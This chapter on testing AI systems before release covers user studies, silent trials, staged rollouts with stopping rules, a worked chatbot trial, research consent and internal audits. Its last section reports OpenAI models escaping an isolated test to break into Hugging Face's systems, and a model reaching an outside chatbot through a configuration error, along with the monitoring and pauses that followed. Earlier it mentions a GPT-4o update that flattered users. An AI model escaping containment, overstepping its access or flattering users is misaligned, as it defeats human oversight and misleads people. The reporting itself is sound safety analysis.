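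A controlled study with recruited people is the first step that can show how a system affects its users. Researchers randomly assign consenting participants to different versions of the product, or to the product and an alternative, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that a developer can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but can hardly anticipate what thousands of testers will type in a study like this.

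OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a study of this kind on loneliness and emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice). They registered their hypotheses in advance. Every week, participants answered standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

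After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the researchers found that voice users ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the neutral voice group scored 0.04 points lower than the text group, and the engaging voice group 0.03 points lower. On an emotional dependence scale from 1 to 5, they scored 0.07 and 0.11 points lower, respectively. These effects are small. Participants' loneliness scores at the start typically lay about 0.77 points from the average, so 0.04 points is roughly a twentieth of the ordinary variation between people. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

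Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot makes the result less useful for a release decision. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those with text. If the voice keeps people talking and longer conversations do harm, that harm is part of the voice's effect, but a comparison at equal usage leaves it out. A company deciding whether to offer the voice would also want to know the total effect.

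Heavier users ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users, even allowing for their levels at the start. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more because of it, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that had no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot was the reason. Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain the fall.

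Many people dropped out or failed to follow the instructions, and only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled (39%) completed the study. If people who reacted badly were more likely to leave, the results look better than they should. The council's study could take a single afternoon and would probably keep more of its participants, but it couldn't detect dependence that develops over weeks.

The OpenAI and MIT study took place after ChatGPT was public, and about half of the participants had been using its text version at least a few times a week. OpenAI could have run the same trial before releasing a new voice, because it supplied the accounts and set each one to the assigned version. This would have delayed the release by a month, plus the time for recruitment and analysis. To base a release decision on the trial, OpenAI would also have needed a limit, such as the largest acceptable rise in emotional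 dependence, and a group that kept the older product.

### Running silently beside existing practice

People recruited for a study know they are in one, and the council's volunteers would be claiming for invented households. In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Evaluators later compare the system's recommendations with the staff's decisions and the outcomes.

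Hospitals have used this method for AI systems. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, where researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. During development, the model scored 0.90 on a common measure of accuracy, on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors its predictions, the score fell to 0.50.

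The researchers traced the failure to differences between the old and new patients in the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys among the obstructed cases, and the format of the ultrasound images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. The team also learned that families knew little about how doctors would use the model, and took this into account when designing what users would see. A desk review might have caught the change in image format, but probably nobody would have noticed the whole problem without running the model on new patients. The useless predictions harmed nobody because the model ran silently.

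A silent trial can't show how people will respond to a system, because they never see its output. The Toronto doctors might have ignored a good prediction or trusted a bad one. The limitation is worse for a chatbot. The council could have the chatbot draft replies to real questions that tenants send to its staff, then ask officers to mark the drafts without sending them. This would test only the reply to the opening question, because the tenant's next message would respond to the officer's reply and not the chatbot's. Silent trials suit systems that make one prediction about one case, such as a tool that flags claims for a fraud check.

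### Staged release with stopping rules

In a staged release, a company offers the system to a small group, checks agreed measures, and widens access only if the results stay within limits. This is the first step at which the system affects a live population, so it can reveal things no earlier step can, such as whether people return to the chatbot when their rent changes. For the same reason, mistakes have real consequences. Under a stopping rule, the company decides in advance which results will pause or end the release.

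The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the average rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. In *GPT-2: 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

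GPT-2's release gave researchers nine months to study the risks, which was unusual at the time, but it had gaps as a trial. Successive stages released larger models rather than admitting more people, since anyone could download each version. OpenAI published no threshold for credibility or misuse that would have halted the next stage. It also couldn't have withdrawn a version, because people would have kept the copies they had downloaded. Its control over timing was limited too, as two Brown University graduates showed when they released their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

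The council would be better placed because staff could switch off the server its chatbot runs on, but it would still have to make sure that somebody does the checks. In Sullivan and Craig Deckard's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast on lessons from other industries, Amanda Craig Deckard says that drug testing after approval does not always happen, even where it is compulsory. She attributes this partly to limited resources and partly to incentives that centre on getting to market. A staged release can reverse the incentive if the next group of users gets access only after someone has completed the checks on the last one.

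### The housing benefit trial in numbers

The figures for the council's trial are invented, but a real trial would use the same calculations. Suppose the chatbot has passed the earlier steps and the council is planning its controlled study. Each participant will get a description of a household for which officers have already worked out the correct claim. Within each language group, a computer will randomly assign people to the chatbot or the existing form.

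The council first has to decide how many people it needs. It expects 10% of English speakers to make a serious error with the chatbot, and wants a good chance of noticing if the rate for Bengali speakers is 15%. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the groups are really the same. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or 683 people in each group after rounding up. The council recruits enough to have 700 finish in each of the four groups, 2,800 in all.

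Smaller gaps need far larger trials. To detect a gap of 2.5 points, the council would need about 2,500 people in each group. Adding categories also increases the total. An equally firm answer for three age bands, with and without a disability, in both languages, would require about 8,400 people across twelve groups for the chatbot alone. So the council has to choose a few comparisons in advance and treat anything it notices about other groups as a reason for further study.

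The officers mark the claims and find these serious errors:

| | Existing form | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 84 of 700 (12%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Bengali speakers | 147 of 700 (21%) | 112 of 700 (16%) |
| Gap, with 95% confidence interval | 9 points (5.1 to 12.9) | 6 points (2.5 to 9.5) |

A different 1,400 chatbot users would have produced a slightly different gap, and the confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the council repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. For the chatbot, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 700 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 700), or 3.5 points on either side of the 6-point gap.

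What the council could conclude would depend heavily on the size of the study. With 200 people in each group and the same error rates, the interval would run from −0.6 to 12.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the supplier could report "no statistically significant difference between languages". A hurried reader would take this to mean that the chatbot treats both groups alike, although the data would fit a gap of 12 points just as well.

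To prevent this, the council can require the whole interval to lie below its limit of five points. A small study then counts against the supplier because it produces a wide interval. A chatbot with a true gap of two points would pass only about 43% of the time with 700 people in each group, and would need about 1,700 in each to pass 80% of the time. Some would call that unfair to a decent product, but without the rule a product could pass because it was tested on too few people.

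The chatbot fails because the interval for its gap reaches 9.5 points. But Bengali speakers' error rate was 5 points lower with the chatbot than with the form (interval 0.9 to 9.1), so if the council rejects the chatbot, they will be left with the form, which is worse for them. If the council releases the chatbot in English only, English speakers will have an error rate of 10% while Bengali speakers stay at 21%, and the gap will grow from 9 points to 11. The council needed the comparison with the form as well because a limit on the gap alone would not have shown these effects.

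The council decides to look for the cause. The officers' notes show that many Bengali speakers left an adult son or daughter off the claim. Under the rules, such a person is a "non-dependant", but the chatbot had translated the term with a word that suggests a young child. The supplier corrects the translation, and the council tests the new version on 1,700 new people in each language. It can't reuse the first group, because the supplier used their mistakes to fix the chatbot and they have now practised the task. This time 170 English speakers (10%) and 187 Bengali speakers (11%) make a serious error. The gap is 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.1, so the chatbot passes.

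The council then offers the chatbot to real claimants in four stages, each with 250 claims in English and 250 in Bengali. Officers check every claim before the council pays it. The council pauses the chatbot in both languages if, at the end of any stage, the error rate across all claims so far is more than five percentage points higher in Bengali than in English. After the first stage, that means at least 13 more errors among the Bengali claims.

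The council can work out beforehand how often this rule would pause the chatbot. If both groups have a true error rate of 10%, the chance of a needless pause after the first stage is about 3%, and later stages add little to it because results accumulate from stage to stage. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, the chance of a pause after the first stage is about 94%. If the true gap is two points, which the council would accept, that chance is about 14%. The council might tolerate this because a pause only sends people back to the form for a few weeks while officers look into the errors.

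Some mistakes are too serious to count in batches of 250. The council could add a rule that staff will switch the chatbot off the same day if it tells someone facing eviction not to claim the benefit when they are entitled to it.

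## What is owed to the people an unfinished system is tried on?

In the first stage of opening its chatbot to real claimants, the council tests it on people who need help with their rent and never asked to join an experiment. Earlier tests used volunteers with invented households. The council could have kept to staff and paid volunteers, but staff know the benefit rules too well, and a volunteer loses nothing if the chatbot gets a claim wrong.

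Any developer that tests a product only on people who have agreed may miss problems that later affect the public. Testing on the public could reveal those problems, but it exposes people to an unfinished system without their consent, which the AI Now Institute complained about in 2018.

Technology companies routinely test their products on the public. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms rarely tell users about these tests and don't ask for their consent. The risk is usually small because most tests compare things like the wording or format of a message.

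### The Facebook experiment

A ranking program selects what appears in each Facebook user's News Feed, because friends post more than anyone has time to read. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook experimented with this selection on 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one from Facebook and two from Cornell University, wanted to know whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact. They published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

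Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer positive posts from their friends, and another saw fewer negative ones. Whenever a user loaded the feed, the program left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The two control groups had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% negative ones.

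The researchers counted the emotional words in what users wrote. For every ten thousand words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words. Both groups also wrote slightly less overall. These effects are tiny, but the researchers calculated that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Posted words are an uncertain guide to mood, since someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news.

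When the paper appeared, critics objected that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research. The outcry had little to do with the size of the effect. The researchers had argued that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, as every user does when opening an account. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) quotes the relevant term, which allowed Facebook to use people's information for "data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". A user who read it would not have learned that Facebook might try to change the emotional tone of their feed. The permission for "research" may not have been in the policy at the time, since a Forbes headline included in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook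 Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list of sources on the affair, dates it to four months after the experiment.

### Where the research ethics rules stop

In the United States, an institutional review board must review federally funded research on people. The board weighs the risks and checks that participants can give informed consent. *Introduction for Regulating Human Research* describes these boards as also managing compliance with federal regulations. Under the main regulation, the Common Rule, researchers should usually obtain consent and let people opt out.

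Cornell's board decided that the Facebook project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers, including the two from Cornell, with designing the study. Verma (2014) responded for *PNAS*, the journal that had published the paper, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and allowing participants to opt out.

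Most company tests fall outside federal rules on research because no federal grant pays for them. Some tests at institutions with review boards also fall outside the rules. Hospitals often class a comparison of two ways to prevent infections as "quality improvement", which the rules don't cover. University researchers can also work through a company's tools. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, used Meta's A/B testing service to show people different advertisements in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's review board approved the study without informed consent because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

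According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), the DETOUR Act, a proposed US law, would have required online services to give notice and get consent for any behavioural or psychological experiment on users, including A/B tests. Without such a law, a company decides for itself what review its tests need. Microsoft's research division built its own ethics review system, which Tsai's *Disrupting IRB* (2015) described as a response to the lack of such processes in industry laboratories.

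Facebook announced its own changes in October 2014. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), the chief technology officer, wrote that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, had more senior people review the plan, and explained the work better, but he did not mention consent. A panel of Facebook researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff would now give extra review to proposals about particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or about deeply personal matters, such as emotions. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) pointed out that the company had not said whether outsiders would check its research and had kept the right to run any experiment it considered appropriate.

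By 2016 Facebook's review process had two steps (Jackman, *Research review at Facebook*, 2016). Researchers first took their proposals to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve something routine, such as a new button colour, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five. That research could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the risks. A former manager of Stanford's review board ran the process, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016).

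The emotion experiment would probably have gone to the group of five, which is an improvement. But MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* describes the five as employees, so the review stayed within the chain of command and users had no part in it. It also relied on someone recognising that a proposal was sensitive. Kramer and his co-authors presented their experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests of which posts users find engaging. A busy manager could have approved it on that description.

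### The case for experimenting on users

Facebook's program already decided which emotional posts people saw before 2012, and nobody had consented to that either. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, argue that people often judge a test more harshly than an untested decision with the same risks. In their 16 studies, 5,873 people read about a decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5.

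In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and on average rated this 3.93. Others read that he put them on posters in every treatment room, and rated this 4.35. A third group read that he assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, to find out which worked better. They rated this only 2.74, although every patient would get one of the two measures other participants had approved of. Telling participants that all patients would later get whichever measure saved more lives made almost no difference.

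None of the descriptions participants read mentioned consent. In the four experiments where Meyer and her co-authors analysed written comments, 18% of people who read about a test complained that patients had not agreed or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a hospital-wide policy. Healthcare workers disliked the tests about as much as the public did.

This attitude can leave harm undetected. In Pearson's experiment, the students who got no encouraging messages attempted more problems than those who did. If Pearson had given everyone the messages to avoid an outcry over the experiment, it would have made the product worse without finding out. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect objections may skip the comparison or run it in secret.

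Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the finding with an example about desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that might give people either one is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody objects to experiments themselves. When they reanalysed seven of the scenarios by comparing each test with the less acceptable of its two policies, the difference nearly disappeared (3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for the worse policy). They had to estimate the figure for the worse policy because each participant had rated only one option.

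Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the test while accepting both policies, but 37% ranked the test as the best option. Researchers were still arguing in 2023 about how widely the effect applies. One team reproduced the original result but concluded from six modified versions that it did not generalise, and Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*.

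A sizeable minority seems to dislike experiments as such, but Facebook's critics were not necessarily confused. Dietvorst and colleagues note that the famous controversies involved something objectionable in its own right. For example, the dating site OkCupid lied to customers about how well they matched.

### Unproven systems and children

In one of Meyer's scenarios, a doctor compares two blood pressure drugs that the FDA has already approved. An unreleased AI system is more like a drug that has not yet been approved. In a trial, one group gets a service with a known record and the other gets a system whose faults nobody has found yet. Meyer and colleagues limit their argument to cases where neither option is objectionable or clearly better, and they accept that people can reasonably demand consent before someone imposes an untested policy on them.

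Their argument still has some force here. If the medical chatbot in the earlier example dangerously reassures one user in a thousand, a company that first tries it on 1% of its ten million users endangers about a hundred people instead of ten thousand, provided it looks for the harm and stops when it finds it. But the company could have tried the chatbot on volunteers first. So the argument supports a live comparison over an unmeasured launch, but it doesn't justify skipping the trial with volunteers.

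A live test also protects nobody if it measures the wrong thing. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update indicated that users liked the update, which turned out to flatter them.

In the slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) says that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools and health systems, often have an ethical duty to experiment. They do have a duty to find out whether what they impose on people works. But a pupil can't switch to another learning program if the new one is bad, so the case for independent review is also stronger.

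The argument is weakest for children. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, children cannot legally consent to a company collecting and using their data. Children are also hard to keep out of a test on ordinary users. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* cites a 2026 Pew survey that found 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. The Facebook experiment may well have included teenagers, since the only condition Kramer and his co-authors give for including someone is that the person viewed the site in English.

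If developers never test with children, children get products that have been tried only on adults. Developers can reduce the problem by starting with methods that need no children, such as scripted conversations and adult testers posing as teenagers, and then recruiting a small group of children who agree to take part and whose parents also agree. Outsiders sometimes find faults only after release. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas.

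### What protections would look like

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, on people in real conditions. *Article 61* requires a developer to tell participants beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause, and to obtain their consent. Participants can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalised. The developer must also explain how they can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. This matters in hiring, because a rejected applicant who only left the test would still have lost the job.

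Two studies of how well AI can persuade people suggest that researchers can often ask for consent despite the usual objection that people behave differently when they know about an experiment. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit discussion group that required posters to disclose AI-generated text. They told the moderators only afterwards and said the study was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Some accounts posed as professionals or as people with a history of trauma, and the experiment ended amid objections from users, moderators and Reddit. By contrast, everyone in the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved the work. The researchers withheld only whether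 the participant was talking to a person or an AI. People who know they are in a study may still argue differently from people on Reddit, but the researchers could compare human and AI persuaders without deceiving a community.

Another difficulty with consent is that people who agree to a trial may differ from those who refuse. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments are less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out. In the housing trial, confident claimants might agree to use the chatbot while anxious ones chose the form, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. The council could check for this by comparing the ages, languages and households of those who agreed and those who refused. It might also get more people to agree by being frank about the uncertainty. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment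 is better and asking whether they would help to find out.

Individual consent is sometimes impossible, for instance when a change to a ranking program affects everyone in a discussion group at once. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) proposes asking for the group's consent, giving public notice or seeking a waiver from an independent ethics board. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the Reddit affair, likewise recommends consulting communities, because the harm to a forum's trust is more than the sum of the harms to its members.

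Participants can also be hurt when a test ends. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. A company that tries a new personality on people for two months and then removes it may cause the same grief, even if the trial goes well. It should warn participants at the start and perhaps let them keep the trial version for a while after the test ends.

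Article 60 of the EU AI Act provides for independent review by requiring the developer to submit a test plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months, extendable once by another six, and the authority can inspect it unannounced. These rules cover only high-risk systems, and only before they go on the market. They don't cover an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot that millions already use, so the company or a body it invites in would have to review that test.

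Researchers often pay people for their time. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that Microsoft's ethics programme reviewed, offered participants shopping vouchers. Compensating people for harm is a separate obligation. If the council's chatbot causes someone to claim too little, the council should pay the difference and any late-rent charge, without making the person prove whose fault it was.

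The choice of participants also determines who bears the risk. Bengali speakers were more likely than English speakers to make a serious error with the first version of the chatbot, but if the trial had left them out, they would have met its faults later, with no officer checking their claims. The council's plan already gives them some protection, and it should also keep the form open to anyone who prefers it. It would be harder to defend a company that tried its riskiest versions on free users and sold the finished product to those who could pay.

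## How do test results become a decision to release or stop?

After a trial, a company has error rates, test records and complaints, and someone has to decide whether to release the product, change it or drop it. The council in the housing example made part of that decision in advance by setting limits, but it still needed people to report a failure honestly and act on it.

In 2020, Raji and eight colleagues published an internal audit procedure meant to organise this work, borrowing methods from aviation, medicine and finance. Eight of the nine worked at Google. Under the procedure, a dedicated team of employees audits a product during development and finishes before launch. Because AI had no general ethical standard, the auditors check the product against the company's own declared principles, such as fairness or privacy.

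### Five stages of an internal audit

The procedure has five stages, which the paper illustrates with an invented consultancy and two invented clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the product team supplies a document describing what the product should do and confirms with the engineers which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of who is likely to be affected and how. The reviewers include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors also write a social impact assessment. The worst outcome for the photo booth is that some customers are annoyed or excluded, whereas a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

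In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the product is being built and who is responsible for each part. They map the people involved, interview engineers and managers, review the development records and start a list of possible failures. The interviews help them spot decisions that each seem reasonable but combine badly. For instance, one engineer might choose a collection of celebrity photographs because it is large, while another makes the camera wait for a broad smile to avoid wasted pictures. Together, these choices could make the booth ignore older customers who smile faintly.

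Interviews can also uncover value judgements that look like technical settings. If the screening tool raises too many false alarms, it overwhelms staff and may separate families that could have recovered, but if it misses cases, children stay in danger. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so the auditors should find out who chose the balance and why.

In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents they need before testing. The product and engineering teams should supply a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from and whom it represents, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If these are missing, the auditors can write them or require the team to do so. For the photo booth, the paper uses figures from a real collection of celebrity photographs,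 in which 77.8% of the people were 45 or younger, so the auditors would know to test older faces.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the product fail. They would show the photo booth faces and expressions that might confuse it. They would give the screening tool a range of family profiles and vary details that correlate with race or income, to see whether its predictions changed. They record the results and rank each risk by likelihood and severity in a chart. Both products raise privacy problems, because one handles photographs of faces and the other children's records.

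In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles, complete the risk analysis and write a summary report. They also work with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. All the documents go into a design history file, modelled on one that makers of medical devices must keep, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The consultancy could go ahead with the photo booth after the engineers had, for example, retrained its model on more varied faces and turned smile detection off until a customer agrees to it. It might suspend or cancel the screening tool, because it would also have to consider whether its team could make the fixes that such a dangerous product needs.

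### Ranking failures by likelihood and severity

In the mapping stage, the auditors start a list of possible failures called a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method common in aviation, chemical engineering and medical devices. Engineers list each way a product could fail, with its cause and effect, and rank the failures to decide which to deal with first. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method to examine ethical risks in AI products on this scale.

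The entries below are invented. Each risk's score is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, both rated from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). This is a common way to rank risks, but the paper itself sorts them into high, mid and low.

| | Photo booth | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The camera doesn't respond to an older customer's smile | The tool rates a child in danger as low risk |
| Cause | The training photographs include few older people | The training records include few families like this one |
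| Effect | The customer gets no picture | Nobody visits, and the child is injured |
| Severity | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 8 | 5 |

Suppose the photo booth's auditors first put the likelihood at 3, because the datasheet lists few older people. They then show the model 200 photographs of smiling people over 65, and it misses 40 of the smiles (20%), compared with 5% for younger people. They raise the likelihood to 4, which, with a severity of 2, makes the score 2 × 4 = 8. After the engineers retrain the model, it misses 12 smiles in 200 new photographs (6%). The auditors lower the likelihood to 2, and the score falls to 4. Severity stays at 2, because a missed smile is still just as annoying. To reduce the severity, the designers would have to change the booth itself, for example by adding a button that takes the picture.

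Multiplying can rank a minor failure above a severe one. A child's injury scores 5 and a missing photograph scores 8, so a team that dealt with the highest scores first would start with the photo booth. A common remedy is to give every failure of the highest severity top priority, whatever its score.

The analysis covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Critics have faulted purely risk-based methods for failing to anticipate the largest effects of new technology, such as its part in the 2008 financial crisis. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, so they recommend adding open-ended "what if" questions. A ranking also doesn't establish the score at which a company should stop a release. Safety engineers usually define a level below which they tolerate a risk. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could develop similar thresholds for ethical risks, such as a maximum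 gap between two groups' error rates, but they don't propose any.

### What insiders can see and what they can decide

An outside tester could also have shown the photo booth 200 photographs and counted its mistakes. But companies often treat their training data as a trade secret, so the tester might not learn what caused them. While the product is still easy to change, an internal auditor can ask the engineers why they chose the training photographs and whether anyone raised the problem earlier.

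An audit under Raji and colleagues' procedure can lead a company to abandon a product if the product's risks outweigh its benefits. This sets the procedure apart from a quality check that assumes the product will go ahead. The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, but the procedure gives them no power to block a launch.

The paper also acknowledges that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. It does not settle how a company should choose which products to audit, so a company could audit the photo booth carefully and skip the screening tool. It also describes auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which conflicts with the usual fast pace of AI development.

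### Microsoft's reviews

A release gate is a point in development that a product can't pass without a review. At Microsoft, the amount of review depends on what people will use the product for. In its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for companies to describe how they manage AI risks, Microsoft says its impact assessment prompts product teams to consider foreseeable uses that they did not design or test the system for. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use" and take extra steps.

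Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for a sensitive use review. A team needs one if foreseeable use or misuse of its product could:

- have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as with cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

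The housing chatbot would probably qualify, because a wrong answer could cost someone their rent money. Misuse counts too, so a team can't avoid review by saying it intended the product for a harmless use.

Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. Over the same 12 months, employees also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for more general review. The process is busy, but these counts don't show how often reviewers changed, delayed or stopped a product.

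In one of the company's case studies, a review led a team to make an image generator's safety filter stricter. The team had found that an innocent request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even though the user hadn't asked for them. The team accepted that the stricter filter would also block some harmless pictures.

Copilot Health, a Microsoft product that answers health questions, also went through a sensitive use review. The team saw a risk that users would leave out important details, as participants did in Bean's trial. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. So the designers made the product ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, judged it for qualities such as clarity and safety, and in May 2026 Microsoft released it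 to selected American adults. This process is close to the sequence of trials described earlier, but the case study gives no error rates and no limit that the product had to meet, so a reader can't tell how bad the results would have had to be to stop the release.

Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In 2019 Reuters reported that the company had turned down a Californian police force that wanted to run face recognition on everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had concluded that officers using the system would disproportionately hold innocent women and members of minorities, because its training pictures showed mostly white men. This is the kind of stop that Raji and colleagues had in mind,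 and the reason was a social harm rather than a technical fault, though turning down one customer is easier than cancelling a product that a large team has spent a year building.

### OpenAI's gates between research, staff use and release

In July 2026, OpenAI research models escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules and published them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

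Each move, from research to staff use to public release, exposes more people and systems to the model. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines any alerts from the period of staff use. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

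OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. But staff are a poor substitute for the public for testing social impact. OpenAI's employees would probably not discover that a chatbot mistranslates a term in Bengali housing claims, or that lonely users come to depend on it.

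Some evidence suggests that the new gates can stop a model. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Such delays put a company at a disadvantage in a race with its competitors. But these came soon after an embarrassing public failure, when caution was easier to defend than usual.

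The September pause came after a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now pauses such work automatically if a model reaches the internet. Like the council's stopping rule for its chatbot, this settles the decision before anyone has a reason to argue for continuing.

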